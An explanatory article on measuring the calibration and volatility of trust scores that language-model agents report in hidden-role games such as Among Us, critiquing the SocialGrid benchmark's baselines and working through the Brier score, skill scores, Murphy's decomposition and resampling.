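# Calibration and volatility of trust scores reported by language-model agents

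## Trust scores in hidden-role games and the two measures applied to them

A trust score is a number from 0 to 1 that one agent reports as its probability that another agent is honest, loyal or reliable. The agents are language models that act over many turns in a shared environment, and researchers usually collect their trust scores in games. In a match modelled on *Among Us*, a video game in which a few impostors hide among a spaceship's crew, the software might prompt one model partway through for the probability that player 3 is a crewmate. The model might report 0.7, then 0.4 when prompted again at the next vote. By the end of the match, it has reported a short series of scores for each of the other players. Researchers measure each series for accuracy, which is how close the scores were to the truth, and for movement, which is how far they shifted from one report to the next.

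### Why researchers use hidden-role games

Trust is hard to grade in ordinary work because a partner who is reliable on one task may be careless on the next, and often nobody finds out whether a piece of work deserved the confidence it got. Hidden-role games, such as the classic party game Werewolf, remove these difficulties. In these games, a secret minority works against a majority that does not know who its enemies are. Each player keeps the same role throughout, and the software that assigns the roles records them, so a researcher can later compare every suspicion with the player's actual role.

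*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) describes the rules of a text version of *Among Us*. Crewmates complete tasks in different rooms and know only their own role. Impostors know one another, kill crewmates when nobody is looking, and pretend to do tasks in between. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the living players talk, then vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing all the tasks or ejecting every impostor. Impostors win when they equal or outnumber the surviving crewmates, or when time runs out. Impostors already know every player's role, so only the crewmates' trust scores are a test of judgement.

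Different games give players different kinds of evidence. Curvo's *The Traitors* describes a simulation in which loyal players have to work out identities through dialogue and reasoning. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves *Among Us* into the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, where impostors can deceive through their actions during the task phase and their claims at meetings. Trust scores may therefore rest on testimony in one game and on observed movements in another, which matters when comparing their accuracy.

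Trust also has a narrower meaning in all these games, where the score concerns only a player's allegiance. An innocent player can still be a very unreliable witness, and an impostor may tell the truth most of the time.

### Terms

A suspicion score is the probability that another agent is deceptive or hostile. When a trust score and a suspicion score refer to the same event, suspicion is 1 minus trust, so a player who trusts player 3 at 0.7 suspects player 3 at 0.3.

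The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs. In a game with five crewmates and two impostors, each crewmate has six other players to judge, two of whom are impostors, so the base rate is 2/6, or about 0.33. A crewmate who has seen nothing should give each of the other players that probability of being an impostor.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Mirakhor asks whether a player for whom an agent reports 0.7 is an impostor with probability 0.7. The agent is well calibrated if about 70 of every 100 players it suspects at 0.7 turn out to be impostors, and the same holds at other levels.

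Discrimination is the ability to give guilty players higher suspicion than innocent ones, whatever the absolute numbers. An agent that suspects every impostor at 0.2 and every crewmate at 0.1 discriminates perfectly but is very badly calibrated. Conversely, a crewmate that suspects all six others at 0.33 is perfectly calibrated over many games, but its scores give it no basis for choosing whom to vote for.

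### The SocialGrid benchmark

*SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies an accuracy measure and a movement measure to the same trust scores, so it serves as a running example here. The game takes place in a gridworld, a map of square tiles on which agents move step by step. The standard layout has four rooms of ten by ten tiles, joined by doors, with five crewmates and two impostors. Each player sees only the nine-by-nine patch of tiles around itself, and walls block the view. Crewmates walk to task stations and work there for 3, 8 or 13 actions, depending on the task, while impostors sabotage and kill.

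A vote follows whenever a player reports a body or presses the emergency button. There is also a scheduled vote every 200 steps in matches of up to 2,500 steps, so a long match can have a dozen or more. Shindo and colleagues left out the discussion phase on purpose. They wanted to test inference from behaviour alone, without letting a persuasive speaker make up for poor observation. (An appendix does describe players writing a statement in their own defence at each vote. The main text is clear that agents do not communicate, so presumably no other player reads these.)

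At every vote, each agent returns its reasoning, its vote or a decision to skip, and a trust score for every other living player. The instructions define 0.0 as a definite impostor, 0.5 as uncertainty, and 1.0 as a definite crewmate. Crewmates also learn the number of impostors from the task-phase prompt, so a crewmate with no other evidence could report either 0.67, based on that number, or 0.5, based on the wording of the scale.

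### The two formulas

Both measures start from a single pair of one voter and one target. T(t) is the trust score that the voter gives the target at vote t, K is the number of votes, and y is the target's true role, 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate.

Trust Brier Score = (1/K) × Σ ((1 − T(t)) − y)², summed over t = 1 to K

Trust Volatility = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ |T(t+1) − T(t)|, summed over t = 1 to K − 1

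In the Brier formula, 1 − T(t) converts trust into suspicion, and the formula squares the difference between that suspicion and the truth. The Brier score ranges from 0, for an agent that is certain and correct at every vote, to 1, for an agent that is certain and wrong at every vote. Volatility ranges from 0, for an agent that never changes its trust score, to 1, for an agent that moves from one end of the scale to the other each time.

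Suppose a crewmate gives player 3, who is an impostor, trust scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 over three votes. The corresponding suspicions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, which give squared errors of 0.49, 0.25 and 0.04. The Brier score for the pair is the mean of these errors, 0.26. The trust score changed by 0.2 and then by 0.3, so the volatility is the mean change, 0.25. The same crewmate gives player 5, who is innocent, trust scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. That pair has a Brier score of 0.07 and a volatility of 0.20.

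Shindo and colleagues then take the mean over all of a voter's pairs. With only these two targets, the crewmate would have a Brier score of 0.165 and a volatility of 0.225. In the real game, a crewmate starts with six targets, four of them innocent, so its trust scores for innocent players carry two-thirds of the weight. Averaging by pair also gives a target who died after two votes the same weight as one who lived to the end. The formulas use one K for everyone, though agents score only living players, and the paper does not specify how to compute volatility for a target with a single report, which would make the divisor zero.

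The paper treats lower volatility as better, although the volatility formula does not include the true role y. If a crewmate sees player 3 commit a murder and lowers its trust in that player from 0.9 to 0.1, the change adds 0.8 to the sum. Lowering its trust in an innocent player by the same amount for no reason would also add 0.8.

### What the crewmates scored

Six models took part in the league: GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Qwen3 30B, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4-reasoning 14B. All are open models, and none is near the frontier at the end of 2026. In each match, one model ran all five crewmates and another ran both impostors. A route-finding program suggested each agent's next move to keep bad navigation from interfering with the social test. The impostors won about 93% of the 952 scored matches, which covered 30 pairings.

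The trust results cover only the matches in this league in which GPT-OSS-120B played the impostors. Most crewmate models had Trust Brier Scores near 0.33, the value labelled as the random baseline. Volatility was high, also around 0.33. On average, a trust score shifted by about a third of the whole scale between one vote and the next, for example from 0.7 to 0.37.

Detection accuracy, the share of non-skipped votes that land on an impostor, was also low. It averaged 29.9% over 36 pairings (the 30 of the league plus each model against itself), compared with 33% for a crewmate voting at random. Llama 3.1 did best at 32% and Gemma 3 worst at 26%. Larger models were not reliably more accurate, and simpler maps did not help. When Shindo and colleagues increased the number of rooms from 4 to 16, the average task score fell from 0.46 to 0.30, but voting accuracy stayed close to 33%. The room experiment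 had only three matches per model and setting, so it could have missed a modest effect.

### What went wrong in the votes

To find out why, the authors sorted 64,184 crewmate votes by searching the accompanying reasoning for keywords. They classed votes containing "no evidence" or "arbitrary" as evidence scarcity, and votes containing words such as "erratic", "stationary" or "near body" as weak heuristics. A mention of seeing a kill or an impostor using a vent counted as strong evidence. Over-trust was identified from the trust scores instead, and covers any vote at which the crewmate gave at least one impostor a score of 0.7 or more. It therefore overlaps with the other groups, and the paper's three failure modes add up to 125% of the votes.

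| Kind of vote | Share of votes | Votes that hit an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scarcity (failure mode) | 15.7% | 32.8% |
| Weak heuristics (failure mode) | 62.8% | 43.9% |
| Strong evidence | 12.5% | 48.2% |
| Other | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Over-trust (failure mode, overlaps with all rows above) | 46.7% | 33.4% |

Shindo and colleagues conclude that language models do not accumulate behavioural evidence from turn to turn and rely on shallow cues that impostors can exploit. The table supports this only in part. Votes under "weak heuristics" hit an impostor more often than votes under "evidence scarcity", and almost as often as votes that cite a witnessed crime, so the shallow cues seem to carry some information. The over-trust threshold is also strict. A crewmate with no evidence should report 0.67, just below the 0.7 that counts as a failure, and with two impostors alive it has two chances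 to reach that threshold. On average, crewmates gave impostors a trust score of 0.532, which is a suspicion of 0.468, well above the base rate of 0.33. This could mean that crewmates could tell impostors from innocent players, or they may have been suspicious of everybody or taken the prompt's 0.5 literally. The paper does not report the mean trust in innocent players, which is needed to distinguish between these explanations.

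A larger problem is that the accuracy figures disagree. Every row in the table except evidence scarcity, over-trust and "other" is far above the main text's 29.9%, and the four groups that do not overlap average 41.6% when weighted by size. The appendix gives the overall accuracy as both 40.2% and 43.1%. The main text's figure may be lower because one calculation weights matches equally and the other weights votes equally, or because impostors' votes were included in the denominator by mistake. Impostors cast 28,158 votes in the league, none of them against a teammate, and adding these to the crewmates' votes lowers 43.1% to 30.0%. This may be a coincidence, but if it is the explanation, crewmates voted more accurately than the 29.9% suggests.

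It would still be unclear whether they beat chance, because chance does not stay at 33%. The authors point out that it rises to 40% after one crewmate has died and to 50% after two. It also falls to 20% if the crew ejects an impostor before losing anyone. The authors keep the fixed 33% because most votes happen early, and because a negative result is stronger if accuracy falls below even the lowest baseline. The second reason holds for an accuracy of 29.9%, but not for 40% or more, where whether accuracy beats chance depends on how many players were alive at each vote.

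Even a result at chance would not by itself show that the models reason badly. A crewmate sees only a small patch of a large map, impostors are told to kill only when nobody is watching, and only one vote in eight cites anything concrete. A perfect reasoner might not have done much better on the same evidence, and the study has no such baseline. The authors also limited the models' reasoning by setting GPT-OSS to low reasoning effort and switching off extended reasoning for the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

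SocialGrid lists other limits: its maps are discrete and reach the models as text, a different prompt could change the results, and the game has no discussion. It adds that the impostors' huge advantage may come from settings such as the waiting time between kills as well as from the crewmates' weakness. Results from a different simulator suggest that such choices matter. Mirakhor ran 21 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a game that also had five crewmates and two impostors but allowed three rounds of discussion before each vote. Their average Brier score was 0.224, clearly lower than 0.33. The comparison is not clean, because that simulator also warns players when someone's claimed whereabouts contradict the movement log, and the crewmates in SocialGrid had no such help.

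### Where the 0.33 line comes from

The 33% baseline for votes is derived in the appendix from the presence of two impostors among six possible targets, but no derivation is given for the Brier score baseline of 0.33. The vote baseline does not carry over to the Brier score, despite the matching figures, because the first measure is a share of correct votes and the second is a mean squared error.

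Several kinds of agent would have a Brier score of 0.33. An agent that reported a new random number at every vote would average 0.33 on both the Brier score and volatility. An agent that trusted all six other players completely would also have a Brier score of 0.33 at the start of the game, because it would be entirely wrong about two of them, but its volatility would be zero. An agent that ignored the game and always reported the base rate would have a better Brier score than either. A crewmate model that scores 0.33 on both measures could therefore be producing noise, or it could be forming real opinions and revising them on poor evidence.

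## The Brier score and what counts as a good one

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to grade forecasters at the US Weather Bureau without tempting them to misreport what they expected, known as hedging or "playing the system". He proposed having forecasters state probabilities and penalising each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and what happened.

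Brier added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so his score for rain or no rain runs from 0 to 2. The modern version for yes-or-no events counts only one of the two outcomes, which halves the score:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (q − y)²

Here n is the number of reports, q is the reported suspicion (1 − T in SocialGrid's formula), and y is the player's true role, coded as before.

### Why the honest report scores best

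Because roles are fixed, a probability of guilt describes the evidence and not the player. Suppose that a share p of all the players who look the way player 3 looks now are impostors, and that a crewmate reports a suspicion of q. With probability p, player 3 is an impostor and the squared error is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p, player 3 is innocent and the squared error is q². The expected score is therefore

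p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not contain q, so the report cannot change it. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The expected score is therefore lowest only when the report is honest, and a score with this property is called strictly proper.

If the evidence supports a suspicion of 0.6, for example, a crewmate that reports 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24. Reporting 0.8 raises it to 0.28, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.40. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that the penalty for a misstatement is the square of its size. The penalty is the same for every p, whether the report is too high or too low. Small misstatements therefore add very little to the expected score, only 0.01 for a report that is off by 0.1.

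People may not always agree with how the Brier score weighs errors. In Hoessly's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.10, which is better than the 0.1125 expected from a forecast of 25%. In *Among Us*, a crewmate who saw no chance that such a suspect was an impostor would therefore have a better expected score than one who put the chance at 25%, even though misplaced trust could get the crewmate killed.

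Squaring the error is essential because the plain absolute error rewards exaggeration, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. If p is 1/3, a crewmate that reports 1/3 has an expected absolute error of 4/9, while one that reports 0 has an expected absolute error of 1/3. Under absolute error, a crewmate with no evidence would score best by declaring everyone innocent.

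### What this guarantees for a language model

The proof shows which report an agent should make to get a low score, but not that the agent is trying to get one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, likewise define propriety for a forecaster who wishes to maximise her reward. Agents in hidden-role games usually have no such reason to report carefully, because nobody tells them about the score. Shindo and colleagues calculated their Brier scores from the logs after the matches. The voting prompt, as their appendix describes it, explains the trust scale, lists suspicious behaviours and sets the output format. Even SocialGrid's reward function for training agents leaves out trust scores. It gives a crewmate 3 points for voting for an impostor and deducts 2 for voting for another crewmate.

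Telling a model about the score may not give it an incentive to score well. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that experiments with people can assume participants prefer more money to less. They think any similar assumption about a language model is hard to justify, and that it is difficult to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulation.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a training reward that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence. A model that has a probability p of being right, and honestly reports p, can expect a reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model has an incentive to find better answers as well as to report its confidence honestly.

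Without such training, the Brier score still measures how good the reported numbers are as probabilities, but a bad score could mean that the agent judged the other players badly or put little effort into the number.

### The logarithmic score

The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to I. J. Good in 1952. As a penalty, it is −ln of the probability the agent gave to the player's true role. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. If an agent gives an impostor a suspicion of 0.01, its squared error is 0.98 and its logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 0.001, they are 0.998 and 6.9. At 0, the squared error reaches its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

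This is a practical problem for trust scores because SocialGrid's scale uses 1.0 for a definite crewmate, and a single 1.0 given to an impostor would make a whole league's average logarithmic score infinite. Researchers could replace 0 and 1 with values such as 0.01 and 0.99, but the limits they choose might affect how the models rank. Such a harsh penalty does make sense where misplaced certainty is disastrous.

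The logarithmic score can also cause problems as a training reward. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, if a model gets one point for a correct answer and a logarithmic penalty based on its stated confidence, an answer that is less likely to be right can have a higher expected reward. With natural logarithms and equal weights, an answer that is 60% likely to be right, given with 60% confidence, has an expected reward of about −0.07. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, has a reward of 0.

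### Reference values for a crewmate

A Brier score means little without knowing what an agent with no evidence would score. At the start of a game with five crewmates and two impostors, the base rate of impostors among a crewmate's six other players is 1/3, so a crewmate that reports the same suspicion c for all six scores (c − 1/3)² + 2/9.

| What the crewmate reports about the six others | Expected Brier score |
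|---|---|
| Every player's true role, with certainty | 0 |
| 1/3 for everybody (the base rate) | 2/9, or 0.222 |
| 0.5 for everybody | 0.25 |
| An independent random number from 0 to 1 for each | 1/3, or 0.333 |
| 0 for everybody (complete trust) | 1/3, or 0.333 |
| 1 for two players picked at random, 0 for the rest | 4/9, or 0.444 |

The base-rate report has a squared error of 4/9 for each of the two impostors and 1/9 for each of the four crewmates. The six errors add up to 12/9, so their average, the Brier score, is 2/9. A report of 0.5 is off by 0.5 whatever the player's role, so its score is always 0.25.

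Random numbers score worse than a constant 0.5 because they add noise. A number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, so its expected score is 0.25 + 1/12 = 1/3. This score is also the same for impostors and crewmates, so it does not depend on the base rate.

Brier drew a similar comparison in 1950. He listed ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale. Brier wrote that a forecaster with no skill should state the climatological probability, which is the long-run frequency of rain and corresponds to the base rate for a crewmate.

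### Why 0.33 is the wrong baseline

Shindo and colleagues conclude from scores near 0.33, the level of random numbers, that the crewmates' trust assessment is "barely above random". The table supports a harsher conclusion about the reported probabilities. A crewmate that answered 0.5, which the prompt defines as uncertainty, for every player at every vote would have done better than the models that scored around 0.33, with a score of 0.25.

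A constant report of 0.5 scores exactly 0.25 in every match, regardless of how the game assigns roles or how long each player survives, so neither bad luck nor hard cases can explain the gap between 0.25 and 0.33. *WOLF* (2025), a study of the game Werewolf, reports scores between 0.28 and 0.29 for villagers, seers and werewolves, so scores in this range are not unique to SocialGrid.

One could object that random guessing is the natural baseline, since an agent without information would guess at random and the benchmark judges votes in the same way. This argument works for votes because every uninformed way of voting has the same expected accuracy, so there is a single chance level. If the game deals the roles at random, a crewmate that votes for a random player will hit an impostor a third of the time, and so will one that always votes for player 2.

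Probability forecasts have no single score that marks a lack of skill. Apart from the agent with perfect knowledge, the agents in the table have no evidence about individual players, yet their scores range from 0.222 to 0.444. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that this is unavoidable for any strictly proper score that averages a separate penalty for each forecast. An equitable score gives all unskilled forecasts of a certain type, such as constant ones, the same expected result, so its expected value could not change with the constant report c. The expected value of a strictly proper score must change with c, because it is lowest where the report matches the probability and higher everywhere else.

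Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that a forecasting system can beat random forecasts and still lose to a constant one. They suggest that the most rational test is whether the system scores better than the best unskilled forecast. For a crewmate at the start of the game, that means a Brier score below 0.222.

An agent can also beat the random baseline without learning anything about the other players. If it drew its random numbers from between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of between 0 and 1, its expected score would fall from 0.333 to 0.271. Random numbers are still a useful comparison for detecting noise, but beating them does not demonstrate skill.

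Other benchmarks already use constant reports as reference points. Kučinskas and colleagues describe the Brier Index, which ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, uses to convert Brier scores to a scale from 0 to 100%. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50% on this index. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Its reference is a model that guesses and always reports 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, while the best two scored 0.103.

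Even that reference can be too easy to beat. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it could have scored 0.143 by reporting 82.7% confidence every time. Trust scores in hidden-role games don't have this problem, because the rules set the number of impostors, so the opening base rate doesn't depend on a crewmate's ability.

An agent that scores 0.33 may still have learned something. Suppose a crewmate accuses two players with complete certainty and clears the other four, and one of the two accusations is right. It has made two errors of size 1, one for the impostor it missed and one for the crewmate it wrongly accused, so its Brier score is 2/6, or 0.333. Yet half of its accusations are correct, compared with a third for an agent that picks at random. This crewmate has useful information but scores poorly because it is overconfident.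 Measuring information and overconfidence separately requires splitting the Brier score into parts.

Hoessly shows that even perfect probabilities can score about as badly as the base rate when the cases are hard to tell apart, so a score close to 0.222 is not necessarily a sign of poor judgment. A crewmate that has spent the match alone in a corridor may have no basis for reporting anything other than 1/3, and 0.222 would then be the best score it could achieve.

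### The Brier skill score

The Brier skill score expresses the comparison with a reference as a single number:

Brier skill score = 1 − (agent's Brier score / reference Brier score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect agent, 0 for one that matches the reference, and negative for one that does worse. With the opening base rate as the reference, a Brier score of 0.33 gives a skill of 1 − 0.33/0.222, or about −0.49. A Brier score of 0.20 gives a skill of 0.10, meaning the agent's error is a tenth lower than that of the base-rate report. Mirakhor's average of 0.224, from a game with the same starting numbers, gives about −0.01, so the average model in that study did no better than one that always reported the opening base rate.

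The choice of reference can change whether a Brier score looks good. Against random numbers, a Brier score of 0.33 has a skill of 0.01, which is close to chance. A crewmate that always reports 0.5 has a skill of 0.25 against the same reference, even though it does not distinguish between players.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, so an agent trying to maximise its skill score might gain by misreporting. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that this problem does not arise if the reference is a constant independent of the forecasts and outcomes being graded. The opening reference of 2/9 meets this condition because it follows from the rules of the game.

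### How the reference changes during a match

The base rate is 2/9 only until the first death or ejection, when it shifts in the same way as the chance level for votes. The best constant report equals the current base rate, and its score is the base rate multiplied by 1 minus the base rate.

| Living crewmates | Living impostors | Base rate among a crewmate's other players | Reference Brier score |
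|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.400 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 = 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0.250 |

The reference never rises above 0.25, so a score of 0.33 is poor at every stage. Smaller differences are easy to misread if the reference stays at 0.222. After one killing, a crewmate that correctly updates its report to 0.4 for everybody else scores 0.24, which would look like a skill of −0.08. After the ejection of one impostor with all five crewmates alive, a crewmate that reports 0.2 for everybody else scores 0.16. That would look like a skill of 0.28, though the crewmate has only counted the remaining players and impostors.

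The reference should also assume only what the agents could know. Some games do not reveal the role of an ejected player. If a crewmate learns nothing from the first ejection, it should still give each of the five remaining players a 1/3 probability of being an impostor. That report scores 0.244 if the ejected player was a crewmate and 0.178 if the ejected player was an impostor. These are fairer references than the 0.240 and 0.160 in the table, which assume that the crewmate knows how many impostors are left.

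For a whole match, a researcher can calculate the reference for each vote and average the results with the same weights as the agent's own score. Suppose a crewmate votes once with everyone alive, again after a killing, and a third time after the crew has ejected a player known to be an impostor. It makes six, five and four reports, with references of 0.222, 0.240 and 0.188. The average over the 15 reports is 0.219. Shindo and colleagues average by pair of voter and target instead, which would give 0.217. Against 0.219, a Brier score of 0.20 has a skill of about 0.09, close to the 0.10 it has against the opening reference.

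The difference is larger between matches that go differently. A Brier score of 0.20 corresponds to a skill of 0.20 when three crewmates and two impostors are alive, but −0.25 when five crewmates face one impostor. Hoessly advises against comparing raw Brier scores across groups with different base rates, and a league can easily produce such groups. A crew that ejects an impostor early lowers the base rate for its later votes, so its raw score may improve even if it learns nothing more about who the remaining impostor is.

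## Splitting the Brier score into calibration, resolution and base rate

A Brier score depends on how well an agent tells impostors from innocent players, how closely its numbers match observed frequencies, and how common impostors are. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that separates these influences:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower values are better, and zero means that the reported probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly. Resolution measures how well the reports sort players into groups with different rates of guilt. Higher values are better, so the formula subtracts this term. The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate.

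### Deriving the three terms

The derivation starts by grouping reports with the same value, for example all suspicions of 0.2. For each group, w is its share of all reports, q is the reported suspicion, and g is the share of its players who turned out to be impostors. The base rate over all reports is b.

Within a group, a share g of the reports has a squared error of (1 − q)², and the rest have a squared error of q². This is the expected score of a single report from the previous section, with g in place of p, so the group's mean squared error is (q − g)² + g(1 − g). The average over all groups is

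Brier score = Σ w(q − g)² + Σ w g(1 − g)

The sum of w(q − g)² is the reliability term. The sum of w g(1 − g) is what the agent would score if its calibration were perfect. It splits again, as in the compact proof in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), because the weighted average of g is b:

Σ w g(1 − g) = b(1 − b) − Σ w(g − b)²

Here b(1 − b) is uncertainty and Σ w(g − b)² is resolution. Resolution is zero when every group contains the same share of impostors. It reaches its maximum, b(1 − b), when each group contains only impostors or only innocent players.

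In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert gives the terms a more practical meaning. Suppose a researcher replaces each report with the share of impostors among the players who received that report. If two-thirds of the players suspected at 0.8 were impostors, 0.8 becomes 2/3. Reliability is how much this replacement lowers the Brier score. Resolution is how much lower the new reports score than a constant report of the base rate, and uncertainty is the score of that constant report. An agent's original reports therefore score lower than the base-rate report only when resolution is larger than reliability.

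### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs ten matches, each with five crewmates and two impostors. In each match, the researcher picks one crewmate and records how strongly it suspects each of the six other players at a vote where everyone is still alive. That gives 60 reports, 20 of them about impostors.

| Reported suspicion | Reports | Impostors among them | Share guilty | Added to reliability | Added to resolution |
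|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.0089 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.0083 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 0.667 | 0.0036 | 0.0222 |
| All | 60 | 20 | 0.333 | 0.0119 | 0.0311 |

The reports of 0.8, for example, have a weight of 12/60, or 0.2. The gap between report and frequency is 0.133, so they add 0.2 × 0.133², or 0.0036, to the calibration term. Uncertainty is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.2222, so the Brier score is 0.0119 (calibration) − 0.0311 (resolution) + 0.2222 (uncertainty) = 0.203.

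Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same score. The 30 reports of 0.2 contribute 4.80, from a squared error of 0.64 for each of the six impostors and 0.04 for each of the 24 innocent players. The reports of 0.5 add 4.50 and the reports of 0.8 add 2.88. The total is 12.18, and dividing by the 60 reports gives 0.203.

Perfect calibration would lower this score only to 0.191. Most of the error would remain because the crewmates could not tell the players apart well enough.

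A reliability diagram plots the same data, with reported suspicion on the horizontal axis and the share of impostors on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point would be on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.2 is on the diagonal and the other two are below it, so the crewmates were too suspicious of the players they suspected most. Reliability is the weighted average of the squared vertical distances from the diagonal, and resolution is the same average for distances from a horizontal line at the base rate.

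### Equal scores with opposite faults

Suppose two agents each make 90 reports, 30 of them about impostors. One is cautious and reports 1/3 every time. Its reliability and resolution are both zero, and its Brier score is 0.222.

The bold agent reports 1 for 30 players, of whom 20 are guilty, and 0 for the other 60, of whom 10 are guilty. It is completely wrong about 20 of the 90 players, so its Brier score is also 0.222. Its reliability and resolution are both 0.056, so they cancel out.

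Rescaling can improve only the bold agent's reports. Replacing each 1 with 2/3 and each 0 with 1/6 lowers its Brier score to 0.167. The cautious agent reports 1/3 for everyone, and rescaling could only replace that with another single number, which would score worse. It needs better evidence or better reasoning to improve.

Two of the crewmates from the previous section score 0.333 with different components. The one that reports random numbers has a reliability term of 0.111 and no resolution. The overconfident one, which is right about one of its two accusations, has a reliability term of 0.125 and a resolution of 0.014. Shindo and colleagues report only total scores for SocialGrid, so the scores near 0.33 fit either description.

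### Recalibration

Recalibration uses past games to learn a rule that converts an agent's reports into better probabilities. It works best when guilt becomes more common as the reported suspicion rises, even if the reported numbers are wrong.

In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), a study of Werewolf with an added jester role, observers who flagged deception with a confidence of around 0.5 to 0.7 were right only about 24% to 39% of the time. At a confidence of 0.95 or more, GPT-4.1 was right every time and DeepSeek-V3.1 99% of the time. The hit rates in the lower range show substantial overconfidence, although the paper describes that range as tracking the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Because hit rates rise with confidence, a rule could lower the middling confidence scores and leave the highest ones almost unchanged.

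*WOLF* suggests that calibration adjustments could improve detection. A strictly increasing adjustment keeps the suspects in the same order, so it would not change which player an agent suspects most. It could help with decisions that depend on the size of the score, such as whether to vote or skip.

Researchers also need to test the rule on games they did not use to fit it. Siegert illustrates the decomposition with 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the one before. The original Brier score was 0.139. Replacing the forecasts with the observed frequencies in five bins lowered it to 0.116, while logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve, lowered it to 0.128. The apparent reliability term was therefore about 0.022 with binning and 0.010 with logistic regression. Siegert left out testing on new data to keep the illustration simple. Since each bin held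 only about five forecasts, some of the improvement from binning probably came from fitting chance variation.

A rule that works on new games of the same kind may fail on different ones. For example, if two-thirds of players suspected at 0.8 are guilty when two impostors are alive, the share may be lower after the crew ejects one.

### Why reports must be pooled

A single voter-target pair has only one outcome, so there is no frequency to compare with the reports. In the earlier example of player 3, an impostor whom a crewmate suspected at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the pair's Brier score was 0.26. The base rate within the pair is 1, so uncertainty and resolution are both zero, and the whole 0.26 falls under reliability. A crewmate that had no evidence and correctly reported 1/3 would appear even more miscalibrated, at 0.444.

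The average that Shindo and colleagues report over such pairs is a valid measure of accuracy, although they describe it as a measure of calibration. To find how much of it is miscalibration, a researcher has to pool reports about many players from many games before splitting the score.

Pooling votes from different stages of a match creates another difficulty, because the base rate changes between stages. If the crewmate from the earlier three-vote example reports the current base rate at each vote, it never distinguishes between two living players, but its 15 reports still have a resolution of 0.0033 because they track the changing base rate.

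Siegert's version of the decomposition offers a solution because it allows references other than the overall frequency. He recommends a stronger reference whenever a simple fallback forecast would be more accurate than the overall frequency. When he graded forecasts of the summer temperature itself, using a score related to the Brier score, a reference based on the previous year's temperature cut the measured resolution by 45%. For trust scores, the natural reference is the base rate at each vote, which gives the counting crewmate a resolution of zero.

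### Dependence between reports

A league can produce many thousands of trust scores, but they contain less information than the same number of independent scores would. At an opening vote, five crewmates make 30 reports about the roles of only seven players. If one impostor behaves convincingly, all five crewmates may misjudge it, and may do so again at the next ten votes.

Treating the reports as independent makes the results look too precise. If the errors of 30 reports in a game have an average correlation of 0.1, the variance of their mean is 3.9 times as large as for independent reports (1 + 29 × 0.1), so the confidence interval should be about twice as wide. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

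A simple remedy is to resample whole games. From a league of 200 games, the researcher draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes all of the game's reports, which keeps together reports about the same player and reports from different observers of the same events. The researcher recalculates the Brier score and its three terms, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results for each quantity as its interval.

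Resampling cannot make up for a lack of games. With three matches per model and setting, as in SocialGrid's room experiment, it can draw only ten different combinations of matches.

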